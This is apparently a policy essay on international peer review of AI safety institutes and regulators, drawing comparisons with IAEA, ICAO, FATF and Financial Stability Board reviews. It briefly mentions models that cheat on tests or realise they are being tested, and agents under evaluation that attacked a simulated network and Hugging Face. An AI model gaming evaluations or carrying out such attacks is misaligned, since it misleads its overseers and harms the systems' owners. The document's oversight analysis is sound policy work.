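| How should evaluators test whole AI systems, and not only models? | Singapore | Build realistic tests around the risks of the particular system |

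Individual institutes wrote these papers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the first guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science itself. The network finished it in time for a July meeting in Seoul. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can grade.

Its most concrete advice is to divide the test questions into three sets. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, use 70 to 80 percent of the questions to improve their prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score. Otherwise they could adjust the prompt to suit the questions being scored, which would raise the score without making the model any better on new ones.

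This precaution costs precision. If a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly and the final set has *n* independent questions, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

If a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, the standard error of its score is 2.8 percentage points with 200 questions, but 6 points if the evaluator keeps only 45 of them for the final score. A five-point difference between two models could then easily be due to chance. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and accepts that the tuning set can be a smaller share of a large test.

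The guidance also tells evaluators to keep full records and to look for models that cheat or realise that they are being tested. It advises them to compare early results with other published scores, including the developer's own, and to investigate large differences, which can reveal a faulty copy of the model. CAISI did this with DeepSeek's figures. The check is sensible, but an evaluator who kept adjusting the set-up until the score matched the developer's would no longer be providing an independent result.

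The document leaves out much of what worried governments in 2026. It does not cover attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, a model's tendency to misbehave, or how to interpret results. The tests of Mythos involved agents attacking a simulated network, and agents that were being tested carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The members plan to give particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

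A more basic gap for peer review is that the network has only described how to carry out a measurement, whereas the IAEA has standards for how a regulator should be organised, funded and staffed. The network's guidance sets no conditions for who appoints an institute's head, who controls its budget or whether the institute can publish a result its minister dislikes. The guidance does recommend preregistration, which helps with independence. Evaluators write down and approve their experiments before they start work on the model, which makes it harder to drop an awkward test under pressure.

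### Where the institutes sit in government

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a government taskforce and took its original name, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It belonged to the science and technology department until July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up that department. AISI then moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector use of AI, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. At the end of November, its website still listed the old department as its parent.

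The move brought AISI closer to the cabinet and the Prime Minister. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, sits in the cabinet (October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office then announced that she would become vice-chair and also advise the government's new AI Taskforce on security (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, can also contact the Prime Minister directly, and they addressed a public letter to him in November (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

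These links should help AISI's warnings reach the people who can act on them. But the new taskforce is also supposed to use AI to promote economic growth, and Leung's earlier role included supporting growth. An IRRS team ought to question such an arrangement in a nuclear regulator. There is no public evidence that the arrangement has changed any of AISI's findings.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave it its current task of developing guidelines for secure AI and helping industry write voluntary standards. CAISI therefore works for a secretary whose department also promotes American business, including AI sales abroad, compares American AI with Chinese AI, and decides which foreigners may use American AI. In June 2026, the department issued the order that cut foreigners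 off from Mythos.

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to METI, the economy ministry that once housed the nuclear regulator NISA. Canada launched its institute that November in the department responsible for innovation and industry. It received C$50 million over five years, much less than the £100 million of public money for the UK's AISI.

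| Institute | Parent body | What else the parent does | Power to demand a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Cabinet Office | AI strategy and AI in the public sector | No |
| US | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Promotes American business and controls exports | No |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under METI (as founded) | Industrial and energy policy | No |
| Canada | Innovation and industry department (as founded) | Promotes Canadian industry | No |
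| EU AI Office | European Commission | Promotes European AI and negotiates trade | Yes, since August 2026 |

All five institutes have a parent body that also promotes AI or the AI industry. This matters less for an institute than for a regulator, because an institute does not license anything. Its value depends on whether it can test what it needs to and publish what it finds, and a minister can interfere with both through its budget or informal pressure.

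AISI also depends on developers for access to their models, and it did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Closer ties, such as AISI's research agreement with Google DeepMind, may give its staff knowledge they could not get otherwise, but these ties also make AISI more dependent on developers.

### Britain and Canada

Some members cooperate more closely in pairs. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026 and have written a joint paper on analysing test records. On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed an agreement first made in May 2024. Under the renewal, described in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on compatible security standards, regularly discuss new capabilities and risks, and share more information. Sensitive reports will go through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that also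 includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

The two governments are also "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities". This commits neither to anything, but staff exchanges could be the most useful part for peer review. A Canadian who spent six months at AISI would see how it chooses its tests, what happens when a developer objects to a draft, and whether ministers ask for changes. A joint exercise shows none of this. An exchange is still different from a review, because the visitor works for the host and nobody asks for a report on its weaknesses. Even a visitor who knows those weaknesses well might not discuss them publicly.

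An arrangement between close allies is also hard to extend. Britain and Canada can exchange sensitive findings because they have shared intelligence for decades through the Five Eyes alliance. Kenya, Singapore, Japan and South Korea belong to the network but not to the Five Eyes, so a system built on the alliance's channels would exclude several of the countries that depend most on foreign models.

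### Whether members review each other

None of the network's exercise reports or guidance documents describes a review of a member institution. The members have compared scores, corrected code and checked each other's grading, but they have not published an assessment of an institute's budget, staffing, legal position or freedom from pressure. They may have discussed these privately, but a nuclear-style review would normally leave more evidence.

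The members' willingness to compare work is still valuable. Singapore let others see that its first mathematics score was wrong, and accepted criticism of its instructions for the graders. A regulator that can admit a technical error to foreign colleagues may find it easier to let them examine its management too.

But in their joint exercises, the members have avoided situations in which independence would matter. They used public tests, mostly on open-weight models, and withheld the models' names from all the 2025 results that could have embarrassed a developer. An institute that was afraid of a company or a minister could have done well in all three exercises.

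## Proposals for an international body to check AI oversight

The network's members compare measurements but do not examine each other's independence, and no government has asked them to. During 2026, politicians and diplomats proposed several bodies or agreements that would go further. Most would check AI models or the companies that build them. A few proposals, mainly from academics, would check governments, and these most resemble the nuclear reviews that Japan and the United States hosted. Some proposals would restrict trade after a bad result, while others mention no consequence.

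### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries or blocs with their own AI laws. It would not license companies or approve models. States would agree on minimum standards of oversight, and each would then write them into its own law and supervise its own developers. The organisation would check whether the law and the supervision were good enough.

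Participating states would enforce certification through their trade laws. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and they could also stop exporting specialised chips to it. Trager and colleagues suggest that certification could require a country to adopt both measures. Each new member would then make staying outside more costly.

The plan covers only civilian AI, presumably because few governments would let foreigners examine their military programmes. Like nuclear peer reviewers, the examiners could work mostly from a regulator's records and interviews with its staff, without access to a developer's model weights.

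The proposal draws on organisations that already review governments, including those for aviation and financial crime. Reviews by these two can have serious consequences even though the reviewers cannot give orders.

### How aviation audits work

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets standards for civil aviation. Its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, requires countries to accept each other's aircraft certificates and pilot licences if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. The safety of passengers landing in Tokyo may therefore depend on an inspector in Bangkok, so Japan has good reason to care whether that inspector is competent. Kenya has a similar reason to care whether American regulators competently oversee a chatbot that Kenyans use.

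ICAO has audited its members' oversight since 1999. Auditors work through several hundred questions on eight elements: the basic aviation law, detailed regulations, the organisation of the authority, qualified staff, technical guidance, licensing, continuing surveillance, and the handling of safety problems. The country's score is called its effective implementation:

EI = (satisfactory answers / applicable questions) × 100%.

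A country with satisfactory answers to 480 of 800 applicable questions scores 60 percent. Each question counts the same, so a country can get a respectable score despite one dangerous gap. ICAO therefore issues a separate warning, called a significant safety concern, when a country lets an airline or other licence holder operate without meeting minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk. ICAO publishes the warning if the country does not resolve the problem promptly. The press calls these warnings red flags.

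Thailand received a red flag from ICAO in 2015. Auditors who visited in January found that its Department of Civil Aviation had not properly checked the airlines it certified. By the end of March, Japan and South Korea were blocking new flights and charters by Thai airlines. ICAO published the red flag in June. In December the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs its own assessments of foreign authorities against ICAO's standards, downgraded Thailand, so its airlines could not open new routes to the United States.

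The Thai department had both run airports and regulated aviation. In October 2015 the government split it up and created a separate Civil Aviation Authority, which re-examined the airlines' certificates. ICAO removed the red flag two years later, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until April 2025.

This institutional reform was much faster than Japan's after its 2007 nuclear review. The restrictions also hit Thai airlines that had done nothing wrong, which gave the whole industry a reason to want a better regulator. Japan's power companies, by contrast, lost nothing when NISA ignored its reviewers.

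### How the financial-crime lists work

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. In its mutual evaluations, officials from other countries assess a government's laws, supervisors, police and courts, and grade its compliance with 40 recommendations. Since 2013 they have also graded its effectiveness on 11 outcomes, such as whether supervisors make banks manage their risks. A government can therefore pass good laws and still get a bad report. Most criteria for AI oversight don't distinguish between compliance and effectiveness in this way.

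FATF can place countries with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" and publish the actions they have agreed to take. It puts the worst cases, such as Iran and North Korea, on a "black list" and calls on other governments to protect their own financial systems. FATF cannot impose fines, but its lists work because banks and foreign regulators read them.

South Africa's evaluation, published in October 2021, found shortcomings on 20 of the 40 recommendations and all eleven outcomes. In late 2022, Parliament passed two laws to fill the gaps. FATF still grey-listed the country in February 2023, largely because it had not yet shown that it was enforcing the rules, and gave it 22 actions to complete. The European Union then added South Africa to its own list of high-risk countries, which required European banks to run extra checks on transactions involving it. South Africa completed the actions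 and left the grey list in October 2025.

Kida and Paetzold estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (International Monetary Fund, 2021) that a listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. The figure deserves some caution because countries on the list often have other problems that deter investors, and it does not show how much South Africa lost. But finance ministers plainly believe that a listing is expensive, and that is enough to make them act.

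FATF has much less influence over the most powerful countries. Its 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, an important safeguard against criminals who hide behind shell companies. The United States has never been on the grey list. One bad grade would not normally put a country on the list, but it is hard to imagine banks treating the United States as a high-risk country even after a much worse report.

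### Whether trade pressure would work for AI

The United States helps enforce the aviation and financial-crime standards, and it has leverage because airlines want to fly there and banks everywhere need access to dollars. In a certification system for AI, the United States and China would be among the main countries examined, because their companies make most frontier models. This seems to me the biggest weakness of jurisdictional certification. It would need a group of countries that could put pressure on the United States without its help.

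Such a group would be stronger than its members are separately. If a developer earns a share sᵢ of its revenue *R* in each country *i*, exclusion from the whole group would cost it

L = R × Σsᵢ.

A country that supplies 0.3 percent of a developer's revenue has almost no influence alone. Thirty such countries together supply 9 percent, and if the EU supplied another 20 percent, the total would be 29 percent. A developer with annual revenue of €20 billion would then lose €5.8 billion a year if the group excluded it. It would have a strong reason to ask its own government for whatever oversight the group required, as Thai airlines did after 2015.

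The ban would also hurt the countries imposing it. When Japan restricted Thai airlines, passengers could use other airlines, but a hospital that lost access to American models might have to choose a weaker model or a Chinese one, and China might not have a certificate either. Each member of the group would be tempted to keep its access while the others enforced the ban. The group could not stop people from downloading open-weight models, and customs officers could hardly tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design an imported car.

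Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, drew attention to this dependence after the United States forced Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. He compared the danger of relying on a few models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. A home state that can cut off its customers overnight has at least as much leverage as they do.

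Controls on chips would not solve this, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. Refusing to export chips could put pressure on Brazil or Canada, but not on the United States.

A milder penalty would be more credible. After South Africa's listing, European banks could still deal with South Africans but had to make extra checks. Governments could likewise require their hospitals and banks to run additional tests on models from countries with weak oversight. Most of the duties that Schwab and colleagues found outside the EU already fall on organisations that use or buy AI, so many governments would have the legal means to do this. The extra cost would make models from well-regulated countries more attractive without depriving anyone of a model.

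### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's proposal goes back to a meeting between G7 leaders and AI executives on 17 June. Hemmadi (2026) reported in The Logic, a Canadian business publication, that Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed a forum where countries could set common standards. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave this account and said Carney had compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, described a consensus on aligning standards "between the democracies", which would leave out China.

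Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that he had discussed an international "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts on 22 September and had raised the subject with other G20 countries a few days earlier. The board would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Solomon did not name any government that had agreed to join.

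He was also cautious about Canada's own role. When asked the next day whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to domestic legislation, including planned rules on chatbots, and to a C$150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). CityNews' *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026) reports that on 3 December he said the world needed such a board very quickly, but did not directly answer when reporters asked whether governments had definitely decided to create it. The board therefore remained a proposal, with no published membership, budget or rules.

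#### How the Financial Stability Board reviews its members

An AI body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018, would differ from the one Solomon described. The G20 created the board in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators from 24 countries and the European Union, including the United States, China and Russia. It looks for dangers to the financial system, coordinates standards and monitors whether members apply them, but it does not approve financial products before banks sell them.

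Members of the Financial Stability Board commit to regular assessments of their financial sectors by the International Monetary Fund and to peer review by each other. In a country review, the board appoints a team of officials from other members. The country fills in a questionnaire, often about how it has responded to the Fund's earlier advice. The team drafts a report, the members discuss it, and the board publishes it with recommendations. The country receives no score and faces no penalty if it ignores the advice.

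The board's review of Switzerland, for example, published in February 2024, recommended giving the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, stronger powers and more resources. This helped people in Switzerland who wanted a tougher regulator. But the review came nearly a year after the large Swiss bank Credit Suisse came close to collapse in March 2023 and its rival UBS took it over in a rescue that the government arranged. The praise for Japan's new nuclear regulator also came only after an accident, the one at Fukushima.

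A Technology Stability Board that copied this system would peer-review AI regulators. Officials from Canada or Singapore could report on whether the EU AI Office has enough staff without needing permission to test a model, which Solomon's version would need every time. If Anthropic or the US Commerce Department refused to share the next version of Mythos, the board would be in the same position as the UK's AISI was with Mythos 5.1.

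Testing models before release would still be valuable if developers and their home states agreed to it, because peer review of regulators alone would not reveal that a new model is good at attacking power grids. But AISI and its counterparts already do such tests, whereas nobody reviews the regulators. The Canadian proposal would therefore add more if it closely followed Carney's comparison with nuclear safety.

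OpenAI helped originate the idea, which is a reason for some caution. Companies often know more about a technology than governments do, and they would save money under a single set of standards. But the Financial Stability Board's members are public authorities, not banks. If a new board gave developers a say in its reviews, it would risk repeating NISA's arrangement with the Japanese power companies, in which the companies wrote the justification for their own exemption.

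### An IAEA for AI, and its critics

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes combining inspections modelled on IAEA safeguards with certification of national regulators. An International AI Agency would monitor how each country oversees its frontier developers, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. The agency could grow out of the existing network of institutes, starting with joint evaluations of frontier models, then adding agreed safeguards, compliance checks and trial inspections of data centres.

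The agency would also promote research and help spread the benefits of AI. The IAEA has a similar double role, since it encourages peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Promotional work may persuade countries without a frontier developer to join, but the agency would then be combining promotion with oversight, which it ought to criticise national regulators for doing.

Belfield's proposal for national oversight builds on duties that governments had begun to impose on developers by 2024. Companies would notify the government before a large training run, and later submit a risk assessment and perhaps wait for approval. Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. Eventually, regulators could block the release of a model that failed independent tests. The international agency would check whether countries carried out this oversight properly.

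One of the methods he describes for the data centres is to send a cryptographic challenge to chips picked at random. A chip that is busy with an undeclared training run may fail to reply in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about the content of the work. If a fraction *f* of the chips are doing undeclared work and the auditor challenges *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

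P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ,

assuming that a challenge always exposes such a chip. If 1 percent of the chips are misused, 300 challenges give about a 95 percent chance of detection. The calculation applies only to chips that the auditor knows about. This is why Belfield also wants a registry in which every advanced chip has its own identity, with random checks on who holds it.

#### Software is easy to copy and hide

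Critics object that model weights, unlike the fuel rods that nuclear inspectors can count, are easy to copy and send abroad. Belfield answers that frontier training is very physical, since it needs enormous data centres, a lot of electricity and a steady supply of the latest chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export control forum, has six to 59 manufacturers.

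Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, developed this reply in more technical detail. They conclude that states could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheating state would have to defeat several of these at once. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to break them, so inspectors could not use the full system yet.

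These replies are convincing about very large training runs but much less so about what happens after training. Once DeepSeek had published R1, an inspector in its data centre could have done nothing about the copies. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if developers could train with far less computing power or spread the work over many sites. The US government's institute judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights are public, was about eight months behind the leading American models. An inspection system that covered only the largest runs might therefore delay the spread of dangerous abilities by months rather than prevent it.

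#### Governments do not agree on the danger

The IAEA plans nuclear inspections around quantities such as eight kilograms of plutonium, which it treats as the approximate amount from which a state could make a bomb. No comparable figure exists for AI. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ computing operations, while Belfield describes 10²⁶ as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the EU threshold but not the other. Governments also disagree about whether to worry most about cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or losing the economic race.

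*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and argues that states can act before they settle every open question. It recommends a treaty with a computing threshold, above which developers would need rigorous oversight, and a structure that can change as research advances. Auditors would examine models, information security and how companies govern themselves. The network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

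A provisional threshold is a sensible way to decide which models to examine. It is less helpful for deciding when to stop one, because institutes that weigh the risks differently could reach opposite conclusions from the same audit. The treaty would also give the institutes far more power than they have now. An institute that could halt the work of a trillion-dollar company would face much stronger pressure from industry and ministers, which would strengthen the case for reviewing its independence.

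#### The IAEA's own failures

Critics object to copying the IAEA's system for AI because of its record with nuclear weapons and because, they argue, AI is easier to hide. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the agency learned the programme's full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency in 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

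Defenders can fairly reply that some of these were failures of governments, not inspectors. In 1992 the IAEA found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match the samples, but the states that could have acted on the warning failed to stop the programme. After Iraq, the agency also gained wider rights of access in states that accept an additional agreement. An AI agency would depend on governments in the same way, so better inspection technology would not be enough.

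The record of nuclear inspections is more useful as a warning about undeclared activity. Iraq hid its nuclear programme at sites that inspectors did not visit, and an AI developer could similarly run its most capable model internally without telling anyone. The whistleblower programmes in Baker and colleagues' scheme may be as important for detecting such activity as any device attached to a chip.

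Inspections also check national authorities to some extent. States under full IAEA safeguards must keep their own system of accounting for nuclear material, and the agency verifies the results. This soon reveals a poor national system, but it checks only the accounting. Belfield's proposed agency would go much further by judging whether a country's AI regulation was good enough to deserve access to chips. It would need standards for regulators that nobody has written.

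### The diplomatic proposals of late 2026

Between September and November 2026, governments and the UN Secretary-General put forward at least four initiatives on the safety of advanced AI. None of them mentions a review of regulators.

| Initiative | What outsiders would check | Would it review regulators? | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by 20 countries, 22 September | Not specified | Not mentioned, but the wording leaves room for it | None stated |
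| Paris Call, 9 November | Models, "where appropriate" | No | None |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | Powerful AI systems | No | None stated |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Whether developers are managing the risks | No | None stated |

The September statement comes closest to proposing such a body. Its signatories, including Canada, Germany, Norway, Ireland, Turkey and South Africa, wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI reached certain levels of capability, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The statement does not specify what the institution would verify, which could include companies' behaviour and whether governments were keeping their promises to supervise them. South Africa and Turkey have both been on FATF's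 grey list, so their officials know how a review of national oversight works and how unpleasant it can be.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave countries a year to agree on a framework. He asked for independent evaluation of AI systems, but a framework could also include duties for governments. The Convention on Nuclear Safety would be an obvious model for a reporting duty. Governments took eight years after Chernobyl to agree on that convention, so a one-year deadline looks optimistic.

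The Paris Call is already agreed, but it requires little of its signatories. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised outside testing in suitable cases and warnings to each other about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A developer that breaks its promise would lose some credibility but would not lose access to any market.

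#### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants members to agree on four "guardrails". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should have reason to be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

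The compact would therefore put independent experts between the developer and the public, but it has a significant omission in that nobody would check the government that hears their warnings. In June the Commerce Department gave other governments no way to judge whether its order against Anthropic rested on sound technical work. Independent experts with access to Fable 5 could have assessed the safeguards, but they would also have needed a mandate to examine the department to say whether it was acting for safety or for some other reason.

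Burnham is offering AISI's expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Countries without their own testers could gain a lot from this offer, but accepting it would make them dependent on the judgement of an institute that is part of the British government. Britain could address questions about AISI's independence by inviting foreign officials to review the institute. The review would cost very little compared with the £500 million that the latest budget provides for testing frontier models, cyber defence and protecting public services.

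The G20 is a promising forum because it includes the United States and China, the home states of the leading AI developers. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both on board. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country can reduce a text to generalities, as Russia did to the public account of Zaporizhzhia at the nuclear review meeting.

#### The American and Chinese positions

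The American government has rejected global AI governance. On the day the 20 countries issued their statement, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States opposed any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. In February his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

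The United States still cooperates when it can choose its partners. CAISI tested Kimi K3 with the British institute in July and belongs to the international network. Washington would probably accept a voluntary review between friendly regulators more easily than a UN body that could certify countries. American officials have conducted and hosted nuclear, aviation and financial reviews for years, so they do not object in general to foreigners examining a regulator.

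China uses much warmer language. Associated Press' *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping, who hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen in November, urged leaders to keep trade and technology development open. Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of the preparatory talks, said members had reached an "important consensus" on AI and were focused on its safe deployment and responsible application, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). In July 2025, China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to coordinate rules and help developing countries share in the technology.

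It is unclear how much scrutiny China would accept in practice. Carney met Xi on 17 November and a day later called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026). Canada's official account of the meeting says that the two leaders would strengthen cooperation on governing AI. EconoTimes points out that the account names no body to organise the work and gives no timetable. Carney suggested starting with ways to monitor AI and to share lessons from incidents.

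Xi's idea of openness presumably includes ending American restrictions on advanced chips. A system that withheld chips from countries that failed certification would look to Beijing like the same restrictions under an international label. China might find a peer review without trade penalties easier to accept. In 2025 it invited a nuclear review team that included Americans, and it belongs to both the Financial Stability Board and FATF.

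A body that both countries could join would therefore probably have to do without the trade penalties that made the governments of Thailand and South Africa respond. Like nuclear peer review, it would have to rely on regulators who want to improve and on domestic reformers who can use a critical report.

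## A review mission to an AI regulator, worked through

Suppose the international network of AI institutes sent a team to review the EU AI Office, as the IAEA sends teams to nuclear regulators. No government has announced such a mission, but the laws, staff numbers and documents the team would find in Brussels are real, so we can work out which parts of a nuclear-style review could go ahead now and which would need new arrangements. The AI Office is the obvious first host because no other member of the network has comparable legal power over frontier developers.

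### The invitation

The invitation would have to come from the European Commission, since the AI Office is not a separate legal entity. The Commission is familiar with this kind of review because, according to the IAEA, it helped pay for IRRS missions to EU member states under agreements that ran from 2011 to 2023.

The network would probably have to make the first approach. If the IAEA thinks a country's nuclear regulator would benefit from a mission, it can recommend one and enclose a draft proposal. Britain, which coordinates the network, could write a similar letter to the Commission. The network would also need a few permanent staff to organise missions. The OECD could perhaps lend them, as it already runs a network of economic regulators.

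Governments usually request a nuclear mission two to three years in advance, but the AI Office has a reason to move faster. The Commission must evaluate the office's work and resources by August 2028, and a team that visited early that year could supply outside evidence. An invitation in early 2027 would leave about a year to prepare.

The two sides would then agree on the scope. A country must now justify any exclusion from an IRRS mission. In Brussels, the team should insist on including the commissioners and their personal staff, because the Commission takes the formal decisions on fines and withdrawals. A team that examined only the office could repeat the mistake of the 2007 mission to Japan, which accepted the regulator's placement under a minister who also promoted the nuclear industry.

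### A standard for the regulator

The network has guidance on how to test a model but none on how to organise a regulator. IAEA staff draft standards for nuclear regulators, expert committees review them, member states comment, and a commission of senior officials endorses the result. The first AI mission would need guidance sooner than a process like this could produce it.

Two existing documents could supply most of a first draft. The OECD (2017) published a checklist for protecting economic regulators from undue influence, based on the experience of more than 80 of them. The IAEA's guide on organising a regulator would also need few changes. It says a regulator should be "free from any pressures associated with political circumstances or economic conditions". Even where the government fixes the total budget, the regulator should be able to move money between its tasks. The regulator should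 also answer to the government and the public, for instance by publishing the results of audits and peer reviews.

An AI standard would need to add requirements that the regulator have a legal right to examine a model before release and a plan for when a developer or its home state refuses. It should also specify how quickly the regulator must be able to act, since a model can spread around the world in the time a nuclear regulator takes to schedule a hearing.

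The EU's own nuclear law would be a useful third source. It requires nuclear regulators to have a dedicated budget and to be separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy, and the Commission would find it hard to argue that equivalent requirements are unreasonable for an AI regulator. The AI Office meets neither requirement, so the reviewers could draft their first recommendation before the mission begins.

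### Self-assessment

A nuclear regulator usually needs more than nine months to assess itself and write an action plan based on the conclusions. The review team receives the results two months before it arrives. The IAEA provides the questions and the software. The AI Office would need a similar set of questions, which the OECD and the network could write once they had agreed on a standard.

Self-assessment is probably least reliable on independence. When IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, reviewed its members, most rated themselves operationally independent, but the reviewers found features in a few of them that could hinder independence. Officials may be too used to an arrangement to see it as a problem, or they may see the problem and not want to report it in a document their superiors will sign.

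The team should therefore collect evidence that does not pass through management. It could survey the staff anonymously and read the answers itself. It could also follow up complaints. Politis reported that the AI Office has separate channels for citizens and businesses, for whistleblowers who work with developers, and for companies that build on other people's models. The reviewers could choose some complaints at random and, with consent, ask the people who made them what happened next.

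### Who would go

The network has many people who can test models but few who have fined a company or defended an order in court. Its members' governments employ people with that experience at other agencies, such as Ofcom and South Korea's data protection commission. Japan's nuclear regulator has hosted several IRRS missions, and its staff know how a host might steer one.

The IAEA wants at least half of a review team to have taken part in an earlier mission, as reviewers or as hosts. It reports that three training courses produced 120 qualified reviewers, and that one course trained 38 people from 29 countries. The first AI mission could not meet the rule with AI regulators, because none would have been on an earlier mission, but it could borrow people who have worked on nuclear, aviation and financial reviews. A team of 20 might have six people from enforcement bodies, five of these veteran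 reviewers, six model testers and three specialists in budgets and public law.

The testers would be the hardest to choose, because the field is small. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office's safety unit recruited one person from Google and another from Britain's AISI, so a British tester could end up judging a former colleague.

The team could borrow the EU's existing test for conflicts of interest. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the office must run its cases, requires the European Commission to consider any contracts an outside expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months when appointing that expert to evaluate a model. A strict version might disqualify everyone at AISI, which has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. A more practical rule would let AISI's testers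 judge the office's technical work but have colleagues with no ties to developers assess its independence.

### Eight questions about independence

The team could organise its interviews and its reading around these questions:

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What would worry the team |
|---|---|---|
| Who can delay or stop a case? | Dates on which drafts went to commissioners' staff and came back | A finished draft that waited until trade talks were over |
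| Do officials who promote European AI influence cases? | Attendance lists and comments on drafts | Comments from an innovation unit on the size of a fine |
| Do developers get equal treatment? | Letters and deadlines sent to Mistral, OpenAI and DeepSeek over similar problems | A longer deadline for one of them, with no recorded reason |
| Who controls money and posts? | Posts requested and granted, and transfers between units | Evaluators sent to promotional work in the middle of a case |
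| Can the staff test what developers tell them? | A random sample of developers' claims, with the office's checks | Conclusions copied from a developer's documents |
| What ties do staff and outside experts have to developers? | Declarations of interest, withdrawals from cases, later jobs | A case officer who leaves to work for the company under investigation |
| Does the office act on warnings? | Alerts from the Scientific Panel, complaints and dated replies | An alert with no written answer |
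| Can it publish bad news? | Successive drafts of a published finding | A main finding that disappeared after political review |

The first question would probably cause the most trouble, because the Commission can legitimately weigh the drawbacks of regulation for political reasons. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that commissioners had yet to decide whether to regulate AI more strictly, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. They may propose a weaker law for that reason, but they should not slow down a case against one company under the present law. A case can also be slow because the office is short of staff or its lawyers are careful, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish these causes from political delay. Dated drafts would show at which stage the case was held up.

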